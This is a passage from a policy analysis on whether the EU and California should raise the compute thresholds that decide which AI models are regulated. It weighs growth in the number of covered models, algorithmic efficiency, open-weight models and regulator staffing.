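| 10^27 FLOP | 8 | 17 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far | 16 | 15 |

A single tenfold increase in the EU threshold would offset growth in the count for only about two years. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, the median count would fall from 77 to 24, but it would be back to 81 by the end of 2028.

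The last row of the table avoids this problem by raising the threshold as the largest models grow. For example, a regulator could look up the largest known model every three months and cover any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. The number of newly covered models would stay at around 15 a year, which would make staffing much easier to plan. But companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the rules applied to them. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest model's compute, which companies often keep secret.

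A moving threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the best models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer after a competitor releases a larger one.

The strongest argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times more efficient each year. At those rates, a developer in 2028 could use between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The new model might fall below even the current EU threshold, and would certainly fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

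A higher threshold could also exclude some important products. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI. Models whose weights anyone can download are another concern, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best of these models were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

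If the threshold were raised, the Commission could still designate dangerous models below it. But the Commission would have to find those models and gather enough evidence to justify each decision, whereas providers above the threshold have to notify it themselves. Raising the threshold could therefore replace some easy work with harder work.

Kumar and Manning suggest the alternative of hiring more staff and making the duties lighter for less risky models. This fits the AI Office's situation better than a large increase in the threshold. The office has enough people to read what all the providers send, and it can already choose which models to test. A higher threshold would mainly reduce companies' paperwork, which may be a good reason to raise it but has little to do with the office's staffing.

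California has even less reason to raise its threshold to relieve its staff, because they do not test models. Based on Epoch's current estimates, a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would cover no developers. Raising the threshold would also save the largest developers little work, because New York and Illinois would still apply the 10^26 threshold.
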